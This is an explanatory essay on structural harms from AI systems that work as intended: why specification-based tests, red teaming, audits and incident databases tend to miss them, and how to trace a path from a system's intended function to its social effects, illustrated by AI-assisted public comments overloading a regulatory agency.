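# Detecting structural harms from AI systems that work as intended

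## What a structural harm is

A structural harm from artificial intelligence (AI) arises because the technology changes the incentives or conditions under which people and institutions act. It can occur even when the system works as intended and nobody misuses it. The software that orders posts on a social network may correctly pick what each person is most likely to read and still leave voters more hostile to one another. A surveillance system that reliably finds an enemy's missile launchers may give the government that owns it more reason to shoot first. AI that lowers the cost of running big companies may leave a market with fewer companies. All of these products would pass a check against their own specifications. The frequency and size of such harms are empirical questions.

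### Accidents, misuse and a third perspective

People worried about AI used to sort its risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda for machine learning, treated accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge, for example, when designers give a system the wrong objective. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something bad, such as a forged video of a politician.

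In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents focuses attention on only the last step in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the machine that misbehaved. Remedies then tend to target that step too, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means looking at how a technology shapes the situation in which everyone makes choices. The idea caught on fairly quickly. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists structural risks alongside accident and misuse risks, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the structural category.

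Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural harm with the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, European armies depended on train timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A state that only wanted to defend itself therefore faced the same pressure to move early as a state that wanted a war. The trains ran as their planners intended. Historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example shows what a structural harm would look like but is poor evidence that one occurred.

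In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) describe reviewers who hesitated over a study showing that antibiotics relieved the symptoms of a certain disease. The finding helped patients, but publishing it might have led doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, and so have bred more resistant bacteria, without anyone behaving badly. They also observe that in the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy involved in targeted political messaging, the public and regulators focused on the illegal sharing of personal data. Anyone with lawful data could still use AI to aim political messages at individuals, the practice that had consequences for elections in general.

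### Two directions, and a test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace causes in two directions. In one, AI changes the structure. If it gives large firms increasing returns to scale, markets move towards monopoly; if it makes machines more cost-effective than workers, employers replace workers; if it makes personal data cheaper to collect and sell, privacy erodes. Analysts had studied this direction most fully for nuclear weapons, where better tracking might expose forces that a state counts on to survive a first strike.

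Structure also shapes AI, because existing incentives affect what people build and how carefully they build it. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed someone, and commentators at first blamed brittle vision software. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained.

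Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a counterfactual to tell the perspectives apart, asking what would have happened if one actor had behaved better. If somebody deters the forger, there is no forged video, and if the engineer takes more care, the machine probably does not fail. In a structural case the risk stays roughly the same, because another actor in the same position faces the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind safety plan that Dafoe co-wrote, extends the test to machines. It defines a structural risk as a harm from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's conduct, one system's alignment (its fit with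 what its developer wants) or one system's safety controls.

The test is good but needs to be applied with care. The Uber case fails it as a single event, because that person would probably have lived if those engineers had left the brake on. It passes only when the test is applied to the risk, meaning what engineers under that sort of pressure tend to do. The result also depends on the size of the actor. If one company ran every news feed in a country, its board might be able to end a harm overnight, so the harm would count as one actor's choice. If ten rivals split the market and each would lose readers by changing first, the same harm to the same readers would be structural. The test is therefore more useful for deciding where to intervene than for judging whether anyone is being harmed.

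### Four working terms

A new road bridge helps to keep three of the recurring terms apart.

Assurance means producing evidence that a system meets stated requirements, through testing, audit or certification. An inspector who confirms that a bridge bears the load specified in the contract is doing assurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, similarly defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures.

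Stress-testing means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. For example, engineers might park far too many lorries on a bridge and watch for cracks. In AI, the term includes red teaming, in which a dedicated team searches for inputs that make a model behave badly. Shah and colleagues would give this team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than a tester can.

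An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely or actual effects on people and society, meant to inform a decision. For the bridge, it would cover the ferry that loses its passengers and the shops on the near bank that lose customers to the far bank. These losses can occur even if the bridge passes inspection and carries lorries safely.

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of political opponents, as distinct from disagreement on issues. Two neighbours may want the same tax rate and the same speed limit near the school, yet each may be dismayed if their daughter marries a supporter of the other's party. People can also disagree without disliking each other, like two old friends who disagree about everything but eat together on Sundays.

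### Whose intention counts

"Working as intended" means that a system meets its designer's specification while people use it for its stated purpose. This definition puts the designer's intent first, but sources differ on whose intent counts. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as its "developer or user" intended, which doesn't settle cases where the two want different things. In their entry on misalignment, they acknowledge that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. Shah and colleagues measure both misuse and misalignment against the developer's intent.

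Schim van der Loeff and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI platform that predicts crop yields under climate change so that governments can adapt land use and prepare for shortages. It forecasts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20 per cent in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize. If harvests elsewhere hold steady, that is a loss of about 2 per cent of world supply. But scarcity raises prices, and growers who expect higher prices hold back stock, which raises prices further. Exporting countries may close their borders to maize exports, as large exporters did in 2008. Poor households could go short of food because of the forecast, before the predicted harvest failure happens.

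The system worked as its designers intended, since they specified accurate forecasts and got them. The grower received the warning he paid for. If the deployer was a company selling to the highest bidder, a practice the paper warns against, it made money. But a food ministry that subscribed to the same service to avert a shortage would say the system had failed. The case fits neither of the older categories, accident and misuse. The forecast was right, so there was no accident, and the grower did not instruct the platform to do anything harmful, so there was no misuse as Shah and colleagues define it.

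The designer's specification is still the most practical basis for judging what was intended, because it is written down and testers test against it, whereas users' intentions are many and mostly unrecorded. Its weak point is the stated purpose. If the purpose is "forecast yields", the platform worked as intended and the hunger is a structural harm. If the purpose is "protect the food supply", the platform failed and the hunger is the result of an ordinary defect. Any harm can be reclassified this way if the purpose is broad enough. It is safer to read purposes narrowly, as descriptions of the task, and to record separately the hopes that people attach to the task.

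### Two neighbouring ideas

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues use "systemic risks" for roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risks. Other writers use the term differently, which causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their introduction defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The definition in their glossary is risks that arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, and not directly from what the systems can do. Both definitions come with a warning that EU law uses the term differently.

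The glossary definition is close to structural harm. The introductory one is narrower in some respects because it covers only general-purpose AI that is widely deployed. That leaves out feed-ranking algorithms and crop models, which are not general-purpose, and a single army's targeting system, which could unsettle a rival without widespread deployment. It is also looser, because it does not require that the systems work. For example, the chapter on systemic risks includes automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which does much of its damage when the output is wrong. The chapter covers only labour markets and human autonomy. Influence and manipulation are classified under malicious use, which is a poor fit for a recommender that nobody is using maliciously.

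Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, goes the other way and widens the idea. He borrows from the study of complex systems, in which small changes can spread through many connected parts and come back amplified, and he divides structural risks by where the trouble starts:

- Antecedent structural causes are conditions that precede the AI hazard. His example is the norm among software developers of publishing their work openly, which can spread an unsafe model to everyone at once.
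- Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms shift what people want to see.
- Deleterious feedback loops join the two. A company hurries a release to stay ahead, a government raises spending because a rival state has a similar company, and the spending gives the company more reason to hurry.

He sees trust, power and incentives as the forces driving all of these, and he maps them at levels from the individual to the global.

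This is a helpful map of what might interact with what, and it includes loops, which a scheme that stops at the last step leaves out. But Kilian's cases include the use of AI to design a biological weapon, which plainly involves malice, and the rushed release of a misaligned model, which plainly involves malfunction. He holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, which may well be true, but a term that fits most risks cannot pick out the ones that occur while everything works. He also concedes that his categories pose a chicken-and-egg problem. His evidence is uneven too, and his claim that content-ranking algorithms drive political polarisation relies a good deal on what is "widely believed" rather than on measurement.

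### Is the category too vague?

An obvious objection is that most real harms mix malice, error and bad incentives, so a "structural" category will have no clear boundaries. In January 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the older categories of accident and misuse in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). He was writing about existential risk (x-risk), the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects, and he thinks most of that risk is structural in the way climate change is. He expects negligent deployment by people who should have known better and who accept some danger to everyone for a large gain to themselves. In the discussion under the post, he wrote that "A known side-effect is not an accident." He objects that "accident" makes such harm sound unforeseeable, while "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a villain.

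Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind plan, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, while "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but worried that the word "accident" leads people to think developers merely need to be more careful. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame.

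Much of this seems to be a disagreement about connotation, though Byrnes himself wrote that he could not tell how much of it was about the word and how much about the path by which disaster would come. Whatever word is used, there is still the question of how to classify harm that somebody foresaw and accepted but did not seek. Lawyers have more precise terms for this than AI researchers do. A comment on a related post lists the legal categories in order: intent; oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm; negligence, where the person ought to have known; and accident. A company can move along this scale without changing any code. For example, it might launch a feed in good faith, learn from its own analysts that the feed makes users angrier at their opponents, and keep running it. The finding changes how much the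 company is to blame but not what causes the anger, and questions about structure concern the cause.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone had already given roughly this reply in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They hold that structure is primarily a perspective on causes and was never meant as an exclusive class of risk. The perspective can apply to an accident, as with the Uber brake, or to misuse, as when academic and reputational rewards push researchers to publish models that others then use to produce misinformation. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk and how much a change in incentives would reduce it. Shah and colleagues similarly describe their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

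The reply works, but a perspective that applies to everything is not enough for detecting a harm, which requires knowing what would count as finding one. One of the post's two authors later commented that the distinction mostly adds confusing abstraction, and that it is enough to remember that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence and incentives, often all together. That may be enough for someone choosing which AI safety project to fund.

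The words "no malfunction or abuse needed" in the definition can serve as a test for detection. The test is to imagine a mixed case without the malice and the malfunction and see how much of the harm remains. It sorts Clarke and Whittlestone's own examples fairly well. Mass misinformation that language models make cheap to produce largely disappears if nobody wants to mislead, so it is misuse with a structural cause. The Uber crash also disappears if a car's failure to brake for a person counts as a malfunction, but this again raises the question of whose intention counts. Where markets drift towards monopoly because AI makes large firms easier to coordinate, the harm remains even without malice or malfunction.

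## Why tests and audits miss harms from systems that work

Testers can find little when an AI system causes harm without malice or malfunction. Most AI testing compares what a system does with a written description of what it should do, and counts any mismatch as a defect. If a harm comes from the system doing what it should, there is no mismatch and the system passes.

### A harm with no failed test

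The argument runs in three steps:

1. In assurance, a system fails a test only when it breaks a stated requirement.
2. A structural harm can arise while the system meets all its requirements.
3. Such a harm therefore produces no failed test, however careful the testers are.

A news feed might be required to rank posts by how likely each reader is to open them, load within half a second, and leave out anything illegal. Testers can check all of this, but no requirement covers how readers feel about the other party's voters a year later, so the tests don't measure it. Testing ten times as many posts would only make testers more confident that the ranking is accurate.

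Adding a requirement helps only after somebody has realised that a harm is possible and tied it to a property of the product that testers can measure. This often works for physical dangers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of automated driving, where engineers take a requirement about what the car should do and derive from it a safety requirement that lowers the risk of collision. A requirement such as "The feed must not make the electorate more hostile" is harder to test because it specifies no quantity, limit or date, and testers can't observe the electorate in a laboratory. Even with a number attached, a company that runs one feed in ten could not meet it alone.

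Engineers who study accidents met this problem long before AI. Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes reliability from safety. A reliable component consistently does what its specification requires. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and it depends on the whole system and its surroundings. A car that won't start on cold mornings is unreliable, but it isn't dangerous while parked in a garage. A level-crossing barrier that always rises ninety seconds after it falls, as specified, is reliable, but it may kill someone when a long goods train takes more than ninety seconds to pass. A better motor would not prevent this, because the fault is in the specification.

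Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, applied this tradition to AI. She objects that AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment with human values. She regards alignment as one type of system requirement, because what people intend and need is a matter of human values. Safety engineers use "safety" to mean preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way, whether the harm comes from a failure to carry out the designer's intent or from the intent itself. In her view, confusing the two meanings has let developers treat evidence that a product does what they meant as evidence that it is safe. She adds that well-intended systems still need a separate risk assessment, because systems that meet well-meant specifications still cause harm.

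Khlaaf's argument is conceptual, and she does not estimate how often such harms occur. She notes that safety, as she defines it, typically aims to protect human lives, the natural environment or monetary assets. A more hostile electorate falls outside these categories, so an engineer could follow her advice faithfully and still not think to look for that harm.

Her criticism of borrowed methods also applies here. Some AI researchers have adopted failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list a machine's parts and ask how each might fail and what would follow. The method suits hardware, where parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, which means they follow from the design and only a design change removes them. A structural harm may involve no failed part, in which case engineers would have no failure to list.

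### One model, one conversation

The specification argument would hold even if testers had unlimited time and access. In practice, four features of AI testing make testers miss more of these harms. The first is the size of what they test.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws on reviews that found that most safety evaluations examine individual responses to prompts written by researchers. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model will write abuse, but a poor way to study an effect that needs two parties. For example, the owners of a surveillance system that finds a rival government's missile launchers can take it to a test range and count how many launchers it finds. The danger comes from what the rival government does once it suspects that its launchers are no longer hidden, which the range test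 can't measure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, the public version of a model may be well controlled while the company's own staff use a riskier one. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help cause harm inside software that chains together many steps. To avoid this error, the paper proposes that independent audits of the companies building the most capable AI cover each company as a whole, including its hardware and how it makes decisions.

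Examining a whole company would be a big improvement on testing one model, but for some structural harms even a company is too small a unit to audit. If several companies run rival news feeds, an auditor could visit every one, find each honest and well run, and never examine the competition that keeps the feeds as they are.

### Looking for an attacker or a known flaw

Red teaming comes from security. Khlaaf explains that this matters because security engineers protect a system from its surroundings, which may contain enemies, whereas safety engineers protect the surroundings from the system. A team trained in security starts by imagining someone with bad intentions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that when evaluators do involve people or test conversations of several turns, they often assume that the user is malicious.

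A scheduling program that Starbucks used in its shops shows what this approach can miss. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how the program matched employees' shifts to predicted customer numbers. Schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied so much that workers struggled to plan their finances or their lives outside work. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship. The program prioritized the company's savings, and nobody had given enough weight to the workers' need for a predictable income.

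A red team might have tried to trick that program into giving somebody a thirty-hour shift. If it had succeeded, the engineers could have fixed the bug, but the workers would still have been harmed by their ordinary schedules. The extra advantages that Shah and colleagues would give a red team help it find hidden failures, but not harm caused by a shop manager's ordinary use of the product.

Other testers work from lists of known flaws, which can be narrow. In a Google DeepMind review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) counted 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, which include stereotyping and abuse. Of these, 23 per cent measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. This is partly because developers adopted two sets of test sentences, Winogender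 and WinoBias, as general tests of social bias, although researchers had built them to test how systems work out who a pronoun refers to. Others then applied the same idea to image generators. Age, religion and disability got much less attention.

Bias is among the most studied problems in AI, yet testers still rely heavily on one convenient measure of it. They are therefore unlikely to find a harm that has no measure. Rauh and colleagues argue more generally that without evidence about context, evaluators can measure only what somebody has already anticipated.

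### The test ends before people adapt

Many structural harms depend on people changing their behaviour, which takes time. NarxCare, another of Hoffmann's cases, is a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing or overdosing on opioids. The company that sells it says the score should inform decisions about care but not determine them. But many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can use the data without a warrant to prosecute doctors as well as patients. Doctors who feared for their licences began to rely heavily on the scores. They prescribed less overall, and some people with chronic pain or several serious illnesses had trouble getting medicine they needed.

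Hoffmann classes this as a failure of human oversight, since doctors were supposed to overrule the score when it was wrong. Wrong scores may well have caused some of the harm. But a correct score could also cause harm, because a patient can be both at risk of an overdose and in pain, and a doctor who fears the licensing board or a prosecutor will respond to the risk rather than the pain. A check of the score's accuracy would not have covered the pressure that this fear puts on doctors.

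Evaluators rarely stay long enough to see this kind of harm. Brundage and colleagues describe current third-party assessments as one-off snapshots, and the most basic audit they propose would take a few weeks to a few months. They want auditors to monitor systems continuously and to withdraw a finding when its assumptions no longer hold. This should work well when the product changes, for example when a company relaxes a filter or gives a model a new tool. It is less clear how it would work when only the courts, employers or schools around the product change.

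Khlaaf's remedy has a similar limit. She would have developers write down an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the specific conditions under which a system should behave properly. She argues that general-purpose models are so hard to assess partly because nobody has done this for them. An assessor who knows that a chatbot is for homework can at least ask how it will affect schools. But the description covers schools as they were when it was written, and it will soon be out of date if teachers respond to the chatbot by giving up essays.

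An evaluation can run long enough to include society's response to a system, but its results will then come after society has responded, when the harm may be hard to undo.

### Harmless answers that add up

Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the standard safety checks, but over time the companion could come to shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence in worrying ways. They call such harms compositional, meaning that replies that look benign individually have a harmful effect together.

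A short test could miss harms in several ways. Small effects may compound, as when a slight bias, repeated many times, changes how somebody makes hiring decisions. Warmth that is harmless in one exchange may lead to attachment over many. Some behaviour also appears only after a few turns. In some experiments, models began to express human-like desires later in a conversation and not in their first reply. A longer test would catch this last kind of harm, but the first two are harder to catch because they involve changes in the person using the system.

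For that reason, Ibrahim and colleagues say that many current evaluations lack construct validity, meaning they do not measure what they claim to measure. A reviewer can mark a reply as manipulative, but that does not show that it influenced anybody. To find out, researchers have to study the people who received it, for instance by measuring their beliefs, decisions or signs of dependence. A reply that no reviewer would call manipulative may also change people's minds very effectively, though Ibrahim and colleagues do not stress this.

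Their proposal still does not measure effects on society as a whole. They recognise that a user can unintentionally harm somebody else, but the measurements they suggest concern the user's state of mind and behaviour, and the quality of what the user and the model produce. Suppose that ten million people enjoy their AI companions and each spends one hour less a week with friends, a total of ten million hours a week. Few of the users would notice a change worth reporting, and an evaluator who interviewed them might find them content. Some of the loss falls on the friends, who may never have used the app and so would not be in the study.

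### How much evaluators cover

Rauh and colleagues searched for evaluations of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other material. They found more than 200 published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and sorted them by how much context each took into account: the model's output alone, a person's interaction with the system, or broader effects on society. Most covered only the model's output. Evaluations of interaction and of effects on society were rare, though less so for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for harms to human autonomy.

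They give three practical reasons for this. An outsider can test a model through its public interface but often cannot see its training data or filters. When companies announce a new model, they tend to publish tests of what it can do. The people who build AI are also familiar with benchmarks but not with long field studies.

The review is dated because its evidence stops at the end of 2023. It is also limited as a guide to structural harm because it covered only publications in English and excluded studies of non-generative systems, which leaves out most research on how social networks rank posts. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation may be missing because nobody did it or because somebody did it and kept the result private.

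A larger and later study asked what developers report. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and in the remaining 20 developers reported on their own models and on other companies' models too. The researchers scored reporting on seven subjects:

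- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

They also interviewed developers at commercial and non-profit organisations.

Researchers found that developers' own reporting was sparse, often superficial and, on subjects such as bias and environmental impact, in decline. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they cannot say with authority where the training data came from or what a model cost to build. The researchers' interviews suggested that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

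Reuel and colleagues call all seven subjects base-level, meaning that a developer can usually assess them without knowing how people will use the model. They exclude society-level effects, including inequality, loss of trust and the concentration of authority. This is reasonable, because these effects depend on where and how people use a model, which its developer often doesn't know. The exclusion means the study cannot show how often anyone measures such effects. Its findings are still discouraging, because developers were neglecting subjects they could have measured in-house.

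Brundage and colleagues come closest to including structural harm but deliberately leave it out. Their proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and what they call "emergent social phenomena". The last category consists of harms that arise between people and AI and fit neither misuse nor malfunction. Their examples are addiction to AI, emotional dependence on it, psychosis that it induces or enables, and the facilitation of self-harm. They judge that company policies and the European Union's code of practice only partly cover this category, and that the Californian and New York laws on advanced AI do not cover it at all.

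These are harms to identifiable people, however. Structural risks are, in their words, "not a design target". Their examples include the gradual loss of analytical skills as people hand such work to machines, economic transformation in general, and greater harm from power cuts because so much of the economy runs on AI. They say they do not oppose auditing for these risks, and that requiring companies to be more open might help others address them.

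Stricter auditing would not close this gap. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors would verify a company's conduct continuously and in enough depth to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. If they become feasible, the public will be able to trust an auditor's answers about the four kinds of risk much more, but those answers still won't cover whether people are losing their skills.

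### What incident databases record

Records of actual harm might avoid the problem, since harm can occur whether or not anyone has written a requirement against it. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that launched in November 2020 and had logged more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann used it to study how AI causes harm, first deriving a list of mechanisms from more than 200 cases and then checking the list against a random sample of 200.

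Three of the six mechanisms in her CSET list are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which is a side effect of putting a system into a particular setting. In cases of integration harm, the system works as intended, nobody means it to be harmful, and nobody is misusing or attacking it.

Besides the Starbucks program, Hoffmann puts ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, in this class. The Chicago police began to roll it out in 2016. An evaluation published in 2024 found that over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers were slower to set out for emergency calls from the public, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest. Even if every alert had been correct, officers responding to alerts would have been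 unavailable for other calls.

Integration harm partly overlaps with structural harm. Hoffmann says it arises when a working system is used in a mismatched context, which suggests that a better choice of context would have prevented it. This is sometimes true, as Starbucks could presumably have given its workers steadier hours without waiting for its competitors. But a structural harm can also occur in exactly the setting the designers intended, where every rival faces the same pressure to carry on.

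The database also records some mechanisms better than others. In the random sample, 89 of the 200 incidents involved an AI failure, more than any other mechanism. This doesn't show that malfunction causes most of the harm that AI does, because the database relies on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that less spectacular mechanisms such as integration harm may be underrepresented. Her method also requires a direct link between what the system did and the harm that followed. A wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is easier to report than a gradual rise in public hostility, because the arrest has a victim, a culprit and a specific date.

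Hoffmann says that some harms never appear as separate incidents, and she leaves them out of her study. Her examples are the effects of AI's energy use, of students' overreliance on AI and of AI companions on human relationships. She wants governments to make incident reporting compulsory, which would probably yield much better information about the systems involved but would not help with harms that produce no incident to report.

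This weakens one piece of support for the auditing proposal. Brundage and colleagues compared their list of four kinds of risk with the 300 most recent entries in the same database. They found that the list covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This is good evidence that the list covers harms that get into the news, but almost no evidence about structural harms, because the database was unlikely to contain any examples that could have shown the list to be incomplete.

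### Was this ever the auditor's job?

An auditor might fairly reply that audits were never meant to catch these harms. A bridge inspector certifies that the bridge will carry its load, and it would be odd to blame her when the ferry loses passengers to it. Brundage and colleagues limit their audits to risks that they can link directly to what a company does or fails to do. This limit makes sense because auditors need a standard to apply and somebody who can act on the result. If a harm would continue after any one company changed its behavior, it is hard to say which company should fail the audit.

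This division of labour is sensible, provided that people who read the certificate understand it. Brundage and colleagues themselves describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud and auditors see their task as more modest. The same misunderstanding can arise with AI, because people can easily take "this model passed its safety evaluations" to mean "this model will be good for us". Khlaaf warns that loose use of safety terms can give people a false sense of safety. An auditor could reduce the risk by listing on the certificate the kinds of harm that nobody examined.

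Besides certifying models, tests of model behaviour can also indicate harms further down the line. Rauh and colleagues complain about missing context, but they still call capability testing a core part of safety evaluation because these indications are important. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a way to make them more trustworthy. Researchers first run experiments with people to establish that a certain model behaviour has a certain effect. Testers can then check new models for that behaviour quickly and cheaply, without repeating the experiment.

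An inexpensive test is only as reliable as the experiment it is based on, and an effect on individuals in an experiment may shrink or grow once millions of people use the system and respond to one another. The test is still useful as an early sign. For example, a tester might find that a new companion app keeps people talking for twice as long as the old one. That isn't a defect, and the company may be delighted, but someone who studies loneliness would want to know about it.

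## Tracing the path from intended function to social effect

Before measuring anything, an assessor has to work out how a system could cause harm by working as intended, because early signs of harm are useful only to someone who has some idea of what they might indicate. This means assuming that the system succeeds and asking what people will do in response, whereas testers usually ask what happens if it fails.

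The work can go in seven steps:

1. State what success means for the system, in the narrow terms of its task.
2. Assume that it succeeds, and that everyone who might use it does.
3. List the people and organisations whose costs, information or options change.
4. Predict how each of them responds.
5. Name the harm that results and the people who bear it.
6. List other things that could cause the same harm.
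7. Choose a counterfactual, and indicators that would show a difference from it.

It is best to wait until the fifth step to identify the harm, because people who start with a harm they already fear can usually find a route to it from almost any product.

### A tool for writing to the government

Many public agencies have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before they adopt it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, considers what happens to this process when AI helps everyone write. Suppose, for example, an agency proposes to allow night flights at an airport and residents can use an AI tool to comment.

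The tool succeeds when a resident types a few lines about what keeps her awake and gets back a clear, accurate comment that expresses what she meant. Somebody may also hope that the tool will strengthen democracy, but that is not part of its task.

Now suppose the tool works for everybody. As an illustration, say the agency has five staff who each read 40 comments a day, so they clear 2,000 comments in 10 working days. If the tool raises the total to 50,000, the same staff need 250 working days, about a year. All the comments come from real residents who mean what they write, and every draft passes tests for accuracy, relevance and tone.

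The tool has made comments easier to write, but staff need as much effort as before to read each one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the effort of writing used to limit comments to a number staff could handle. Organised campaigns also benefit. They used to hand out a form letter, which staff could read once and count, but now every supporter can send a different letter.

Residents who hear that the other side has sent thousands of comments have good reason to send more. The paper compares this to a congestion game, a model in which each person who uses a limited shared resource, such as a road, slows it down for the others. Here the resource is the agency's attention. In many settings the agency has a legal duty to accept and process everything it receives, so it can't stop reading. It could sort the comments with AI, but a filter that wrongly set aside 2 per cent of 50,000 would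 exclude the comments of 1,000 people (again, an illustrative figure). It could also require more complicated forms or charge for faster handling, but these measures would favour an airline with lawyers over a tenant living under the flight path.

This could cause two harms. The agency could become overloaded, so that decisions come late, or people with few resources lose their say when the agency protects itself. Officials could also misread the comments, even if the number of comments stays the same. They often treat fluency, structure and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that these signs lose their meaning once ghostwriting is everywhere, even if strong identity checks keep out fake commenters. An official might then mistake 300 letters made eloquent by the tool for a sign of deep local anger.

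The tool may also do good. The paper acknowledges that comment processes have long favoured organised and well-funded groups, and the tool may let a nurse who works night shifts comment for the first time. The assessor therefore has to count the voices the process gains as well as those it loses.

Floods of paperwork also have causes other than AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for public records that places such as Maricopa County had to take substantial staff time away from running elections. The activists needed no advanced tools. The case supports one link in the path, that a flood of requests can tie up an office, but it also shows that an assessor who finds a flood can't assume AI caused it. An unusually controversial proposal, a cut in staff or a simpler website could also lengthen the queue.

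The counterfactual is the same proposal at the same agency without the tool. Nobody can observe that, so the assessor needs a stand-in, such as similar proposals from before the tool came out or agencies in places where residents couldn't get it. Useful indicators would be the number of comments per proposal, the days between the deadline and the decision, the share of comments that staff read in full, and who wrote the comments that the agency cites in its decision. The number of comments would not be enough by itself, because a rise could mean that more people are taking part.

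Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue for this mechanism but don't measure it. The path traced so far is a hypothesis, with some support for one of its steps.

### Would a better-aligned model help?

Before deciding what to measure, it helps to know whether a better model would remove the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish risks that persist however well developers align a model from risks that alignment methods themselves cause. Overload is the first kind because it comes from cost and scale. They write that "a perfectly aligned model still makes it cheap to overwhelm a public comment system".

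Alignment methods also tend to narrow the range of ideas that a model expresses, because developers train it to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe. Thousands of residents who use the model might therefore send comments that describe the noise in much the same terms, and an unusual but important argument might never reach the agency. Developers could train for more variety, but they would give up some consistency and perhaps some safety.

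The paper also describes limitations that better alignment research could reduce. If the agency sorts comments with a model whose explanations don't match how it reached its decisions, a resident can't find out why her comment disappeared. More faithful explanations would help her, though they wouldn't shorten the queue.

The claim that overload persists under perfect alignment depends on what alignment means. If it means doing what the user wants, the claim is right, since each resident wants to send a comment. If it means serving society as a whole, a perfectly aligned tool might combine similar comments or tell a resident that her neighbour has already made the same point. But a company that built such a tool could lose its users to a rival that simply sent what they wrote. Competition would then sustain the overload, and changing one model would not stop it.

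### Three levels of evaluation

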